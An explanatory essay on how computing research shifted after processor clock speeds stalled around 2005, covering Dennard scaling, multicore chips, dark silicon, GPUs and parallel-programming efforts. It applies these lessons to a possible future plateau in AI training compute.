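# How research priorities shifted when hardware scaling stalled, and the lessons for AI

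## What stopped in 2005, and what a plateau in AI compute would mean

For more than a decade, AI developers have trained their largest models on rapidly growing amounts of computing power, or compute, and many plans for AI research assume that this growth will continue. A compute plateau is a period in which the compute available to AI stops growing or grows much more slowly. No plateau has begun as of December 2026, so any account of one is an inference.

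The nearest precedent for a plateau in AI compute comes from ordinary processors. Between the mid-1980s and the early 2000s, their single-thread performance, the speed at which they run one sequence of instructions, grew by more than 50 percent a year, and most programs sped up without anyone rewriting them. Around 2005 that growth slowed sharply, and computer researchers turned to parallel software, energy efficiency and specialised chips. How much of this applies to AI depends on exactly what stopped around 2005.

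### Dennard scaling and its end

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described what happens when engineers shrink a transistor, the tiny electrical switch that chips are built from, and lower its voltage in the same proportion. If the transistor's dimensions, voltage V and current I are all divided by k, the power it draws, V × I, falls by a factor of k². Its area, length times width, also falls by a factor of k², so power per unit of chip area stays constant. Engineers call this rule Dennard scaling.

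Circuits also get faster. The time a circuit takes to switch is proportional to CV/I, where C is its capacitance, the charge it stores per volt. C falls by a factor of k while V/I stays the same, so the circuit switches k times faster, and the clock that paces the chip can run k times faster too.

The scaling factor k was typically 1.4 per generation of chips, according to *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a study by the National Research Council, an advisory body to the US government. With that value, engineers could fit twice as many transistors into the same area (1.4² is about 2) and run them 40 percent faster without extra cooling.

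The rule failed because designers could not keep lowering the voltage. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, which has to fall along with the supply voltage to keep the transistor fast. But a transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, because heat gives some of its electrons enough energy to cross the barrier that holds back the rest. This leakage grows about tenfold for each 100-millivolt drop in the threshold. Thresholds started at around 800 millivolts, and for a long time the leakage was too small to matter. By the 90-nanometre generation of chips, it had begun to affect the power use of the whole chip, and voltages almost stopped falling.

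The energy of one switch is proportional to CV², and power is that energy times the number of switches per second. The table shows both cases after one generation at k = 1.4, assuming that clock speed still increases by a factor of k.

| Change over one generation | Voltage falls by k | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor area | 1/k² ≈ 0.51 | 1/k² ≈ 0.51 |
| Clock speed | k = 1.4 | k = 1.4 |
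| Energy per switch | 1/k³ ≈ 0.36 | 1/k ≈ 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² ≈ 0.51 | 1 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | k² ≈ 1.96 |

With the voltage fixed, each transistor draws as much power as its larger predecessor, but twice as many fit in the same area. Power density therefore grows by k², roughly doubling each generation. Air can cool a chip of up to about 130 watts, and by the early 2000s manufacturers already found the fastest processors hard to cool cheaply. In May 2004 Intel cancelled two planned processors, and clock speeds soon levelled off.

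Designers had also been raising clock speeds by doing less work in each cycle. In the late 1980s one clock cycle lasted 60 to 90 basic gate delays. By 2003–2004 they had cut it to between 12 and 25, mostly by splitting each instruction into more and shorter stages, so clock speeds rose much faster than Dennard's rule alone allowed. These changes also increased power use. The National Research Council compared Intel's Pentium 4 with its older i486 as if both used the same transistors, and found the Pentium 4 about 6 times faster at 23 times the power. Part of the growth before 2005 was therefore a one-time gain that would have run out even if voltages had kept falling.

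### Why extra cores were only a partial remedy

Transistors went on shrinking after 2005. Manufacturers used the additional ones to build multicore chips, which carry several processors, or cores, each slower and thriftier than one big processor would be. A multicore chip speeds up only software that can divide its work. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. If a fraction p of a program's running time can spread evenly over n cores, and the rest has to run in sequence, then

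speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

If 90 percent of a program's work can be split among cores, the program runs 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/16) = 6.4 times as fast on 16 cores as on one. Adding more cores can never make it more than 10 times as fast, because the sequential tenth still takes as long as before. Before 2005, every program ran faster on a new processor. Afterward, the gain depended on p, the fraction of the work that could run in parallel, and programmers had to work to raise it.

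### Three kinds of plateau

An AI developer's chips have to cover training, experiments, and inference, which is the running of finished models for users. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), used to train a model. Experimental compute is the computing power used for trial runs and research, excluding the final training run. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance (Epoch AI, *AI software progress*). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and others estimate this progress mainly by comparing published models from different years.

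A frozen stock of chips, with new chips only replacing worn-out ones, would be the harshest plateau. Developers could still train new models, since a fixed stock delivers the same number of operations every year, but a larger training run would have to take chips away from experiments or users. Level spending alone would not freeze the stock, so it would probably take something drastic. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025 and that AI chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. On those figures, if spending then stayed level and no chips were retired, the stock would still grow by a factor of about 1.9 in the next year, 1.6 in the year after and 1.5 in the third, with the yearly factor eventually approaching 1.3.

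Slower growth is the milder case, and it is what happened to processors in 2005, when single-thread performance kept rising but at a fraction of its old rate. If AI compute grew 1.5 times a year, it would match the growth rate of the best years of the single-thread era, but this would still be a severe slowdown for laboratories used to four times a year.

A cap on the size of single training runs would be another kind of plateau. The total stock of compute could keep growing while the compute used to train any one model could not, perhaps because of a law or an agreement between developers, or because no developer was willing to pay for a larger run. Researchers could then have more compute for experiments every year and test more ideas. This might have nearly the opposite effect on algorithmic progress from a frozen stock, so anyone who predicts the effects of a plateau needs to specify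 which kind they mean.

### Why AI compute is unlike processor speed

In 2006, no manufacturer could make a much faster single core at any price, because the thermal energy of electrons limited them all. By contrast, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the training compute of the most notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, primarily because developers used larger supercomputers. The largest now contain more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and draw as much power as a medium-sized city. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models alone has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run in its published figures, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though companies have disclosed little about their newest models.

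Spending has contributed more to the growth in AI compute than better chips have. The large cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, while chip performance per dollar has risen 30 percent a year. Together, these increase compute about 2.2-fold each year. Adding processors speeds up neural network training because most of the work is multiplying large matrices, which divides well across many processors. In Amdahl's law, p, the fraction of the work that can be done in parallel, is close to 1.

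A plateau in AI compute would differ from the 2005 stall in ways that could make it both easier and harder to overcome. Money, electricity or construction times could end the growth long before physics did, and growth could resume if investors started spending again. The 2005 stall came from leakage current, a physical limit that could not be reversed this way. But AI already uses parallel computing, which was how computer researchers kept making progress after 2005. Each new generation of chips could still perform more operations per second on work that could be divided up. If the stock of AI compute stopped growing, the total number of operations per second would be limited, and parallel programming could not raise that limit. Researchers would have to get more out of each operation.

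### Compute growth in late 2026

AI compute is still growing very fast. Epoch AI measures the stock in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The figures are rough because companies rarely disclose exact sales, and most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a plausible range that spans a factor of about two.

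Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an October 2026 finding that new capacity is doubling every nine months. That is about 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for chips. Growth may have slowed further since, but Epoch AI does not find this slowing statistically significant and notes that it may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

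Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted more than $210 billion in capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent on a year earlier. The companies' forecasts for the full year add up to $720–740 billion, which Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts at nearly three times the level of two years before. Early guidance suggests they will spend more in 2027. But the spending is straining their finances. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was about $62 billion over the past twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier, and in the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

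Cash flow need not be the immediate limit on AI compute. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centres and chips in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt that outside investors have since committed to the buildout. Google and the chip company Broadcom agreed to cover part of the losses if payments stopped, which lowered the interest on most of the debt. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without such a guarantee, at 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on the largest guaranteed portion. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to stop frontier growth in the near term, but its evidence comes from one company whose revenue then grew fivefold in about five months. Lenders may be less willing to fund a laboratory whose sales grow more slowly.

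A slower-acting limit is that the leading laboratories cannot outgrow the rest of the industry indefinitely. OpenAI's computing power has roughly quadrupled each year while the world's total has tripled, so its share has risen. A rising share is a one-time gain, like the shorter clock cycles of the 1990s. In Epoch AI's illustration, two laboratories that together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total would hold about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could grow no faster than the industry. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

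Epoch AI's other argument concerns lead time, the delay between planning a project and putting the resulting model to use. In an analysis based on mid-2025 figures, Epoch AI reasoned that investors will scale up in steps of perhaps ten times, waiting for each step to show a return before deciding on the next, because they will not commit hundreds of billions of dollars at once to a technology with uncertain returns. The wait gets longer as the steps get bigger, because each new scale needs something that takes longer to build.

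| What the next step needs | Investment by one laboratory | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

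Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. If the trend at the time had continued, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times push that to around 2035. The one-year figure is uncertain, since elsewhere in the same article Epoch AI uses eight months and says it could be four. It also acknowledges that determined builders can beat the usual schedule, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and that better forecasts of economic returns would shorten investors' wait.

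Events since Epoch AI's forecast support its mechanism better than its timing. OpenAI's compute spending was growing about 2.2 times a year when Epoch AI wrote, and the company's president later testified that it would triple in 2026, to $50 billion, which would be an acceleration. But delivery delays have begun to show up in company accounts. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late with capacity. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief as saying that "we still have demand that exceeds supply". In 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, had also forecast a slowdown.

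The lead-time argument applies to a laboratory's whole stock of chips, and training runs could grow faster than the stock for a while. Epoch AI expected that laboratories could keep raising training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. They would have little room to continue after that. If the stock grows 2.5 times a year and the largest run grows 5 times, the run's share of the stock doubles every year, so a laboratory that starts at 10 percent reaches 40 percent after two years and 80 percent after three. Unless the laboratory used fewer chips to serve its users, it would have to take them from experiments, and new algorithms would become harder to find while its largest training runs were still growing.

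## The historical record: what computer researchers worked on before and after the stall

Computer architects, who design processors and the systems around them, took up parallel machines long before 2005 and then mostly dropped them in the 1990s. In the early 1980s, single processors were too slow for weather prediction, astrophysics and military image processing, so architects studied how to connect many processors and let them share memory. *A Retrospective Recount of Computer Architecture Research* (Anjum, Hwu and Xiong, 2019) calls the years from 1991 to 2000 a dark age for massively parallel computers and special-purpose chips. Neither could compete with ordinary microprocessors, which were improving so quickly that people in the field came to call them "killer micros".

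A team needed four to five years to design a new chip and move software onto it. At 50 percent growth a year, ordinary processors became five to eight times faster in that time (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1 and 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6). A special-purpose machine designed to be ten times faster than the ordinary processors of the day was therefore only 1.3 to 2 times faster than their successors when it reached the market, and ordinary processors overtook it within two years. Rewriting a program for a parallel computer was similarly hard to justify, since it took a lot of skilled work and a faster ordinary processor would soon run the old version just as well. The Berkeley computer architect David Patterson (2008), in *The Parallel Revolution Has Started*, put the failure rate of parallel computer companies at 100 percent, listing Thinking Machines, MasPar and Kendall Square Research among the failures.

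AI developers now face a similar calculation. If a laboratory's compute grows fourfold a year, then in the two years a researcher spends on a method that cuts the compute needed tenfold, the laboratory's compute grows sixteenfold without any new ideas. The comparison with the 1990s is loose, because a faster processor in 1995 cost about as much as the one it replaced, while a laboratory pays for its extra chips and benefits from a cheaper method immediately.

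### The break, 2003 to 2005

Herb Sutter, a software architect at Microsoft, explained the stall in clock speeds to programmers in *The Free Lunch Is Over* (2005), before most of them had noticed it. He dated the stall to the beginning of 2003. Intel's chips had passed 2 GHz in August 2001, and on the earlier trend the first 10 GHz chip should have been on sale by early 2005, but the fastest then ran at about 3.4 GHz. In 2004, Intel cancelled two processors in May, postponed a separate 4 GHz chip in the middle of the year, and abandoned it that autumn. Intel and AMD released their first dual-core PC processors in 2005. IBM had sold a dual-core server chip, the Power4, since 2001.

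Experts were slow to adjust their forecasts. The 2005 edition of the semiconductor industry's shared roadmap of expected improvements still projected that clock rates would pass 10 GHz in 2008 and 15 GHz in 2010, although Intel's clock rates had been nearly flat for two years. The 2007 edition cut the projection sharply, but Intel's products ran slower than even that. By 2008 Patterson was advising his audience to plan on clock rates rising by perhaps 8 percent a year. A forecaster watching AI compute could make the same mistake, since two flat years barely change an extrapolation from a long trend.

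The "free lunch" in Sutter's title was the speed that old programs gained from new hardware without any change to their code. He traced it to higher clock speeds, more work per clock cycle, and larger caches (the small, fast memory on the chip itself). He expected only larger caches to keep speeding up existing programs. Two 3 GHz cores would not match one 6 GHz core, even on programs that could use both, because the cores had to coordinate. Sutter expected the switch to concurrent programming, in which a program does several things at once, to be as big as the move to object-oriented programming in the 1990s. He also warned that a new software technology needs at least seven years before most programmers can rely on it.

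### The Berkeley report and the money that followed

In February 2005, a group of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, from circuit design, programming languages, scientific computing and several other fields began meeting weekly to discuss parallel computing (Berkeley Lab, 2008). In December 2006 they published *The Landscape of Parallel Computing Research*, which became the best-known research agenda of the period. It claimed that successful chips with very many cores could reset the industry's plans "for the next 30 years" (quoted in HPCwire, *Our Manycore Future*, 2007).

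The group presented its case as pairs of old and new conventional wisdom. Patterson and his co-author John Shalf discussed several of these pairs in an interview with HPCwire, a trade publication for high-performance computing, and Patterson gave another in his 2008 talk.

| Old conventional wisdom | New conventional wisdom |
|---|---|
| Programmers can wait for a faster processor | Only parallel programs will get much faster |
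| A program that runs less than n times faster on n processors is a failure | Any speedup from parallelism is a success |
| Each chip generation brings a higher clock rate | Each generation doubles the cores at about the same clock rate |
| Desktop designers pursue speed at any cost | Power use and cost come first |

The report describes the move to parallelism as "a retreat from even greater challenges" in building fast single processors.

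Chip makers planned to double the number of conventional cores with each generation. The Berkeley group expected this to work for 2 to 8 cores but to bring diminishing returns at 16 or 32. They recommended aiming for thousands of much simpler cores per chip, which they called manycore, because simple cores deliver the most computation per watt, per unit of chip area and per dollar of development cost. They also proposed testing new designs on 13 recurring patterns of computation and communication, such as dense matrix operations, instead of the usual benchmark programs.

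They also preferred autotuners to conventional compilers. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions using general rules about what tends to run fast. An autotuner generates many versions of the same routine, with different data layouts and ways of dividing up the work, then runs them on the machine and keeps the fastest. Patterson reported results for multiplying a sparse matrix (one that is mostly zeros) by a vector. Autotuning raised the median speed from 0.6 to 1.9 billion operations a second on a four-core AMD machine, and from 1.0 to 1.5 billion on an eight-core Intel machine. On an eight-core Sun chip it rose only from 2.7 to 2.9 billion. Even after tuning, the AMD code reached about a tenth of its machine's peak rate, and the Intel code about 2 percent.

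In March 2008, three years after the meetings began, Intel and Microsoft announced $20 million over five years for two Universal Parallel Computing Research Centers (Intel, 2008). Patterson led the one at Berkeley, and Marc Snir and Wen-Mei Hwu led the one at the University of Illinois. The companies had considered 25 institutions. Illinois added $8 million, and Berkeley applied for $7 million from a state programme, so the total could reach $35 million. Berkeley planned for 14 faculty members and 50 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and Illinois planned for about 20 faculty members and 26 graduate students and researchers.

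In 2009 Berkeley Lab described the industry as having already moved to parallel chips without a strategy for writing software for them. The only precedent came from scientific computing, where programmers had moved to massively parallel machines in the early 1990s. Shalf called the first five years of that move extremely difficult, and 10 to 20 percent of the programs had still not moved by 2007.

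### What architects published

The clearest record of how research changed comes from the International Symposium on Computer Architecture (ISCA), a leading conference in the field. Anjum and colleagues collected the abstract of every ISCA paper from 1973 to 2018, then used software to extract phrases and count how many abstracts contained each one, mostly in five-year periods.

In 2001–05 the most common phrase was SPEC, the name of the standard benchmark programs for single processors. Architects also published heavily on ways to make one processor do more at once. These included speculation, in which the processor starts work before it knows whether the program will need the result, and the design of register files, the tiny memories that feed data to the arithmetic units. In 2006–10 coverage of register files and of superscalar processors, which issue several instructions per clock cycle,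 fell steeply. Energy efficiency was among the phrases that gained most, and multicore processors and power consumption joined the leading topics. Anjum and colleagues call this one of the most dramatic shifts in the conference's history. By 2011–15 power consumption and energy efficiency were the top topics.

Counting phrases has limits. The method counts "chip multiprocessor" and "multicore processor" as separate topics although they mean the same thing, so one appears to decline when researchers only changed their vocabulary. A mention in an abstract does not measure a paper's quality or influence. ISCA is a hardware conference, and most research on parallel languages and software tools appeared elsewhere, so the counts miss much of the work the Berkeley group wanted. The counts also cannot separate the effect of the stall from other changes in the same years, such as the growth of large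 data centres and mobile phones, which would have drawn attention to energy anyway.

A second study, *Fifty Years of ISCA* (Upasani, Sinclair and colleagues, 2023), uses citations, which at least measure influence. It lists the most-cited paper from each year of the conference. The list also shows that power and multicore chips mattered greatly after 2000, but it puts the start of the change earlier. In five of the six years from 1998 to 2003, the most-cited paper was about power or heat, beginning with a 1998 method for avoiding wasted speculative work. The leakage problem was visible in each new generation of chips, and some architects were working on it well before clock speeds stopped rising. Researchers might have a similar warning if electricity or construction delays stalled AI compute, but almost none if investors withdrew.

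Citation counts favour recent work, because architects publish about five times as many papers a year at the top conferences as they did in 1990, and each paper cites more. Upasani and colleagues say that almost all the most-cited papers of 2003–2012 were about multicore chips or the connections within them, but their list for those years includes papers on memory technology, data-centre power supply and GPUs. Both studies have co-authors who took part in the events they describe. Hwu co-led the Illinois centre, and Patterson, who co-wrote the citation study, led the one at Berkeley.

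Upasani and colleagues also found that several older papers had an early burst of citations, went through a quieter period and became popular again once Dennard scaling ended. One, from 1995, introduced a set of test programs for parallel computers and is now the most-cited ISCA paper. Another, from 2000, introduced a tool for estimating a processor's power use. Researchers facing the stall could return to work that the killer micros had made unprofitable, so some of the work that seemed new after 2005 was a revival of older research. An AI plateau might similarly send researchers back to methods they set aside while compute was growing.

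### Dark silicon

In the late 2000s, many researchers expected core counts to reach the hundreds or thousands, according to *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2013). The same team had already challenged that expectation in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2011), which forecast that power would limit multicore chips just as it had limited single cores. Dark silicon is the part of a chip that must stay off because the chip cannot power or cool all its transistors at once.

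The forecast combined three models. The first, for transistors, used two sets of projections from the 45-nanometre generation to the 8-nanometre one. The industry roadmap had clock speeds rising 3.85-fold over those five generations while the power drawn by the same circuit fell to 0.12 of its starting value. A more cautious projection had clock speeds rising only 1.34-fold and power falling only to 0.22. After five generations, 32 cores fit where one did before, and on the roadmap's figures they would together draw 32 × 0.12 ≈ 3.8 times as much power as the chip can handle.

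The second model describes what a core costs. The team gathered data on 152 real processors and fitted curves to the most efficient designs at 45 nanometres. If q is a core's speed on a standard benchmark, the power it needs in watts is roughly

P(q) = 0.0002q³ + 0.0009q² + 0.3859q − 0.03.

A core with a score of 10 needs about 4 watts and one with a score of 30 needs about 18, so tripling the speed takes more than four times the power. A similar curve, A(q), gives the area.

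The third model puts cores together on a chip. For a chip with identical cores, the number that can run is

N = min(chip area / A(q), power budget / P(q)),

that is, whichever of area and power runs out first. When power runs out first, the remaining area is dark. Amdahl's law then gives the speedup,

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p)/S(q) + p/(N × S(q))),

where p is the parallel fraction, as before, and S(q) is the speed of one core compared with the baseline processor. The team repeated this for chips with a few powerful cores and for GPU-like chips with many weak ones. They included layouts in which one large core handles the sequential part of a program. For each program in a set of highly parallel benchmarks they searched for the best possible design.

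Even with the roadmap's figures, the best designs left 21 percent of the chip dark at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8 nanometres. The average projected speedup by 2024 was 7.9, compared with 32 if performance had doubled in each of the five generations. The "nearly 24-fold gap" in the abstract is the difference between these two numbers. As a ratio, the chips would fall short by a factor of about four. A speedup of 7.9 over the 16 years from 2008 is about 14 percent a year.

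*Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* (Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar, 2011) disputed the forecast within months. It argued that a chip can keep all its cores on by running them at a lower clock rate, an option Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues had set aside as inefficient for a single core. According to an article in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, designers now rarely need to power down large areas because they split products into several small chips and make each in the most suitable manufacturing process.

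The model's pessimistic assumptions about power were sound, but some of its other inputs were too optimistic. Desktop processors peaked at around 6 GHz in 2024, less than twice the 3.2 GHz of Intel's fastest 45-nanometre chip in 2008 and far short of the 3.85-fold rise in the industry roadmap. The cautious projection was closer on clock speed.

People who read dark silicon as a forecast of computing power in general were misled. In October 2013 Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, asked Esmaeilzadeh why it threatened the historical growth in computing performance. Training compute for AI kept growing fast. The 2011 model describes a single chip of fixed size and fixed power running ordinary parallel programs, and AI developers were not limited by any of those conditions. They bought more chips, supplied each with more power, and used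 chips built for the arithmetic their programs needed.

### Specialised chips and GPUs

If a chip cannot run all its transistors at once, a designer loses little by filling the idle part with circuits that each do one job and stay off the rest of the time. These circuits save much energy because a general-purpose core uses most of its energy on fetching, decoding and scheduling instructions, and little on the arithmetic. Hardavellas (2012) cites measurements in which ordinary multicore processors used 157 to 707 times as much energy as custom-built circuits.

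Mixing different kinds of core also makes programs faster. Suppose that 10 percent of a program has to run in sequence. On 100 small cores it runs 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100) = 9.2 times as fast as on one. Replacing ten of the small cores with a single large one that is only twice as fast halves the time the sequential part takes, and the speedup rises to 1 / (0.05 + 0.9/90) = 16.7. "Welcome to the Jungle", Sutter's sequel to his "free lunch" article, is about this turn to mixed processors. In a later discussion that Cadence reported on its blog, everyone agreed that the future lay in chips for particular domains, though Cadence sells software for designing such chips.

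The specialised processor that mattered most, the graphics processing unit (GPU), came from the games industry. GPUs compute the colours of many pixels at once, so their makers had never depended on single-thread speed. GPU cores ran at about half the clock rate of ordinary cores, and designers used the saved power for more parallel work and faster memory. Nvidia's 2007 chips had 128 cores, and that year the company released CUDA, a programming system that let people use its GPUs for general calculation. Nvidia and several universities then produced libraries and teaching material. By the early 2010s the United States, China and Japan were building large supercomputers with GPUs.

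In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto used Nvidia GPUs to train AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images, on 1.2 million pictures. AlexNet won the annual ImageNet competition by a large margin, and Nvidia quickly built cuDNN, a library for neural networks. In the citation study, the top ISCA papers from 2015 onward are mostly about machine-learning chips. One of them, Google's 2017 paper on its Tensor Processing Unit, is the second most-cited in the conference's history.

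The stall helped GPUs because ordinary processors were no longer improving fast enough to make special-purpose hardware obsolete, as they had in the 1990s. If single-thread performance had kept growing 50 percent a year from 2005 to 2012, ordinary processors would have become about 17 times faster, and the GPU's advantage would have been much smaller. The stall did not create GPUs, though, and it was only one reason for AlexNet's success. AlexNet also succeeded partly because it happened to suit the machines that existed, which some researchers call winning the hardware lottery.

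Academic architects followed this change more than they led it. The three researchers behind the phrase study summarized it on the blog of SIGARCH, the professional group for computer architecture. They noted that GPUs became a major topic at ISCA only in the 2010s, and they encouraged academia to set industry trends as well as follow industry's roadmaps. The most-cited ISCA paper of 2010 set out to debunk claims that GPUs were a hundred times faster than ordinary processors. The architects who studied the hardware stall most closely had not singled out neural networks as the application that would benefit most from its aftermath.

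Specialisation would probably yield smaller gains in an AI plateau. By 2005, general-purpose computing had gone two decades without much specialisation, and large savings were available. AI already runs on chips designed for matrix multiplication, which their makers have been improving for a decade. Developers could specialise further, perhaps for one type of model, but savings of several hundredfold would be hard to find again.

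### What became of parallel-programming research

In 2007 Patterson argued that the computer industry had to make parallel programming work, and many research groups took up the problem. The results were mixed, and the approaches that tried to spare ordinary programmers from changing how they worked were the least successful.

Automatic parallelisation, in which a compiler divides an ordinary sequential program among cores, would have been the easiest option for everyone. It worked for some scientific programs, which mostly repeat simple loops over large tables of numbers. In *The Potential for Using Thread-Level Data Speculation to Facilitate Automatic Parallelization*, Steffan and Mowry reported in 1998 that compilers had had little success with other software, because it uses memory in complicated ways and a compiler cannot tell which parts are independent. They proposed guessing that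 parts of a program were independent, running them in parallel, and redoing any part where the guess proved wrong. A decade later the Berkeley group still considered automatic parallelisation a failure, arguing that compilers were good at arranging individual instructions but could not invent a new parallel algorithm.

Transactional memory had a more eventful history. When several cores share data, programmers usually protect it with locks, so that only one core can change it at a time. Mistakes with locks are easy to make and can freeze a program or silently corrupt its data. With transactional memory, the programmer instead marks a block of code as a transaction. The hardware runs it as if no other core existed, checks whether another core has touched the same data, and if so discards the result and tries again.

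Researchers first proposed transactional memory at ISCA in 1993. Interest returned as single-processor performance stalled, and the most-cited ISCA paper of 2004 was on transactional memory. *Transactional Memory Coherence and Consistency* (Hammond, Wong and colleagues, 2004) proposed a computer that would run everything as transactions, citing the rising power use and design complexity of single processors. By 2007 a Stanford team had an eight-processor prototype on reprogrammable chips that ran 100 times faster than a software simulation.

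Intel added hardware transactions to its commercial processors in 2013, twenty years after they were first proposed, but had to disable them on those chips a year later because of a bug. Intel's version could track only about 22 kilobytes of changed data, and IBM's POWER8 could track 8. A transaction that exceeded the limit failed on every retry, so programmers had to write a fallback version that used locks, which removed much of the benefit. IBM dropped the feature from its POWER10 chips, and Intel later switched it off on many of its own. Hardware transactions survive mainly as a way to speed up programs that already use locks.

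Approaches that left the difficult work to a few experts did better. The Berkeley centre expected about 10 percent of programmers to write fast parallel libraries and the other 90 percent to combine them without thinking about cores. Today's deep learning software is organised in much the same way. A researcher describes a neural network in a few lines of Python, and libraries such as cuDNN, written by specialists, divide the work among thousands of arithmetic units. Autotuning is also still used inside numerical libraries, though their users seldom know about it.

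The forecast of core counts held for GPUs but not for PCs. The Berkeley group hoped the number of cores would double every two years. At that rate, PCs would have gone from four cores in 2008 to about a thousand by 2024, when most desktop processors had between 6 and 24. GPUs did reach thousands of cores by Nvidia's count, although each of these is closer to a single arithmetic unit than to a core in an ordinary processor. Patterson foresaw part of the reason PCs fell short. He told HPCwire in 2007 that if programmers could not make ordinary software parallel, computing would move into large data centres, where a company such as Google serves millions of users at once and the work divides easily.

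The Berkeley centre also chose five laptop or phone applications that it thought would need all those cores. Two were speech recognition and searching personal photographs by content. Both became everyday uses of highly parallel hardware within about a decade, but through neural networks that developers trained on GPUs in data centres.

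## Measured effects of the stall on firms, applications and algorithms

Before the stall, every firm that bought new computers got the extra speed, so economists had no comparison group and could not easily measure what the speed was worth. The switch to multicore chips created one, because firms whose software was not parallel missed out on the extra speed.

### Firms with the wrong software

Neil Thompson, who studies computing and innovation at MIT, treated the switch as a natural experiment, an outside event that affects some groups more than others. He followed Swedish firms from 2001 to 2007 and compared them by how parallel their software already was. The firms had chosen that software while processors were still speeding up. *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2023) describes the change in chip design as a surprise, which means few firms could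 have prepared for it. If firms with parallel software pulled ahead only after the switch, the new chips are the most likely reason.

Thompson found that firms with ill-suited software gained much less from later chips in total factor productivity, the output a firm gets from a given amount of labour and capital. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports more broadly that firms' ability to use modern chips explained a substantial fraction of their productivity growth after 2005.

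Thompson's data cover only the first two years or so of the multicore era, before most firms could have replaced their software. Firms with parallel software may also have differed in other ways that began to matter around the same time, such as employing better programmers. Because the study compares firms with one another, its result leaves out any loss that all of them suffered.

For AI, the closest match to the stall is a cap on the size of training runs, because total compute could keep growing. Laboratories that learn a lot from many small experiments might then pull ahead of those that depend on very large runs. A frozen stock of chips is a weaker match because there would be no growing resource that some laboratories could use better than others.

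### Five applications that ran on growing compute

Thompson and his colleagues then asked how much particular applications owed to compute. They collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, Go programs since 1990, temperature forecasts by the US weather agency NOAA, entries in a protein-folding competition, and BP's exploratory offshore oil wells. For each they fitted a line of the form

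performance = a + b × log₁₀(compute),

so b is the gain from ten times as much compute. They also repeated the analysis on changes between successive data points. This is a stricter test, because any two quantities that both rise over decades will look related.

| Application | Gain from tenfold compute | Variation that compute explains | Gain in the stricter test | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
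| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 93 | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 209 | 104 |
| Weather, three days ahead | error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% | 0.21°F | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 7.5 | 5 |
| Oil drilling (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 22 | 33 |

An Elo rating is based on a player's results. A player rated 242 points above an opponent should score about 80 percent of the points.

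The much-quoted finding that computing power explains 49 to 94 percent of the improvement comes from the third column. That regression also credits compute with any other improvement that rose in step with it, including better algorithms. Thompson and colleagues cite a test in which a modern chess program, running on a single PC processor from 1994, would have played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov. In the late 1990s, IBM needed a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second to reach that level. The 88 percent share for compute in chess therefore does not mean that algorithms contributed only 12 percent. In the stricter test, compute explained 3 percent of the variation in chess.

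The protein result is based on only five of about 200 papers, because the rest didn't give enough information to work out their compute. As a check, Thompson and colleagues used experiments that increased only the compute given to one folding program. In their regression table, ten times the compute adds less than one point out of 100, although the accompanying text gives a gain of 3 to 8 percent. If the table is right, most of the 6.7 points came from better methods that arrived together with bigger computers.

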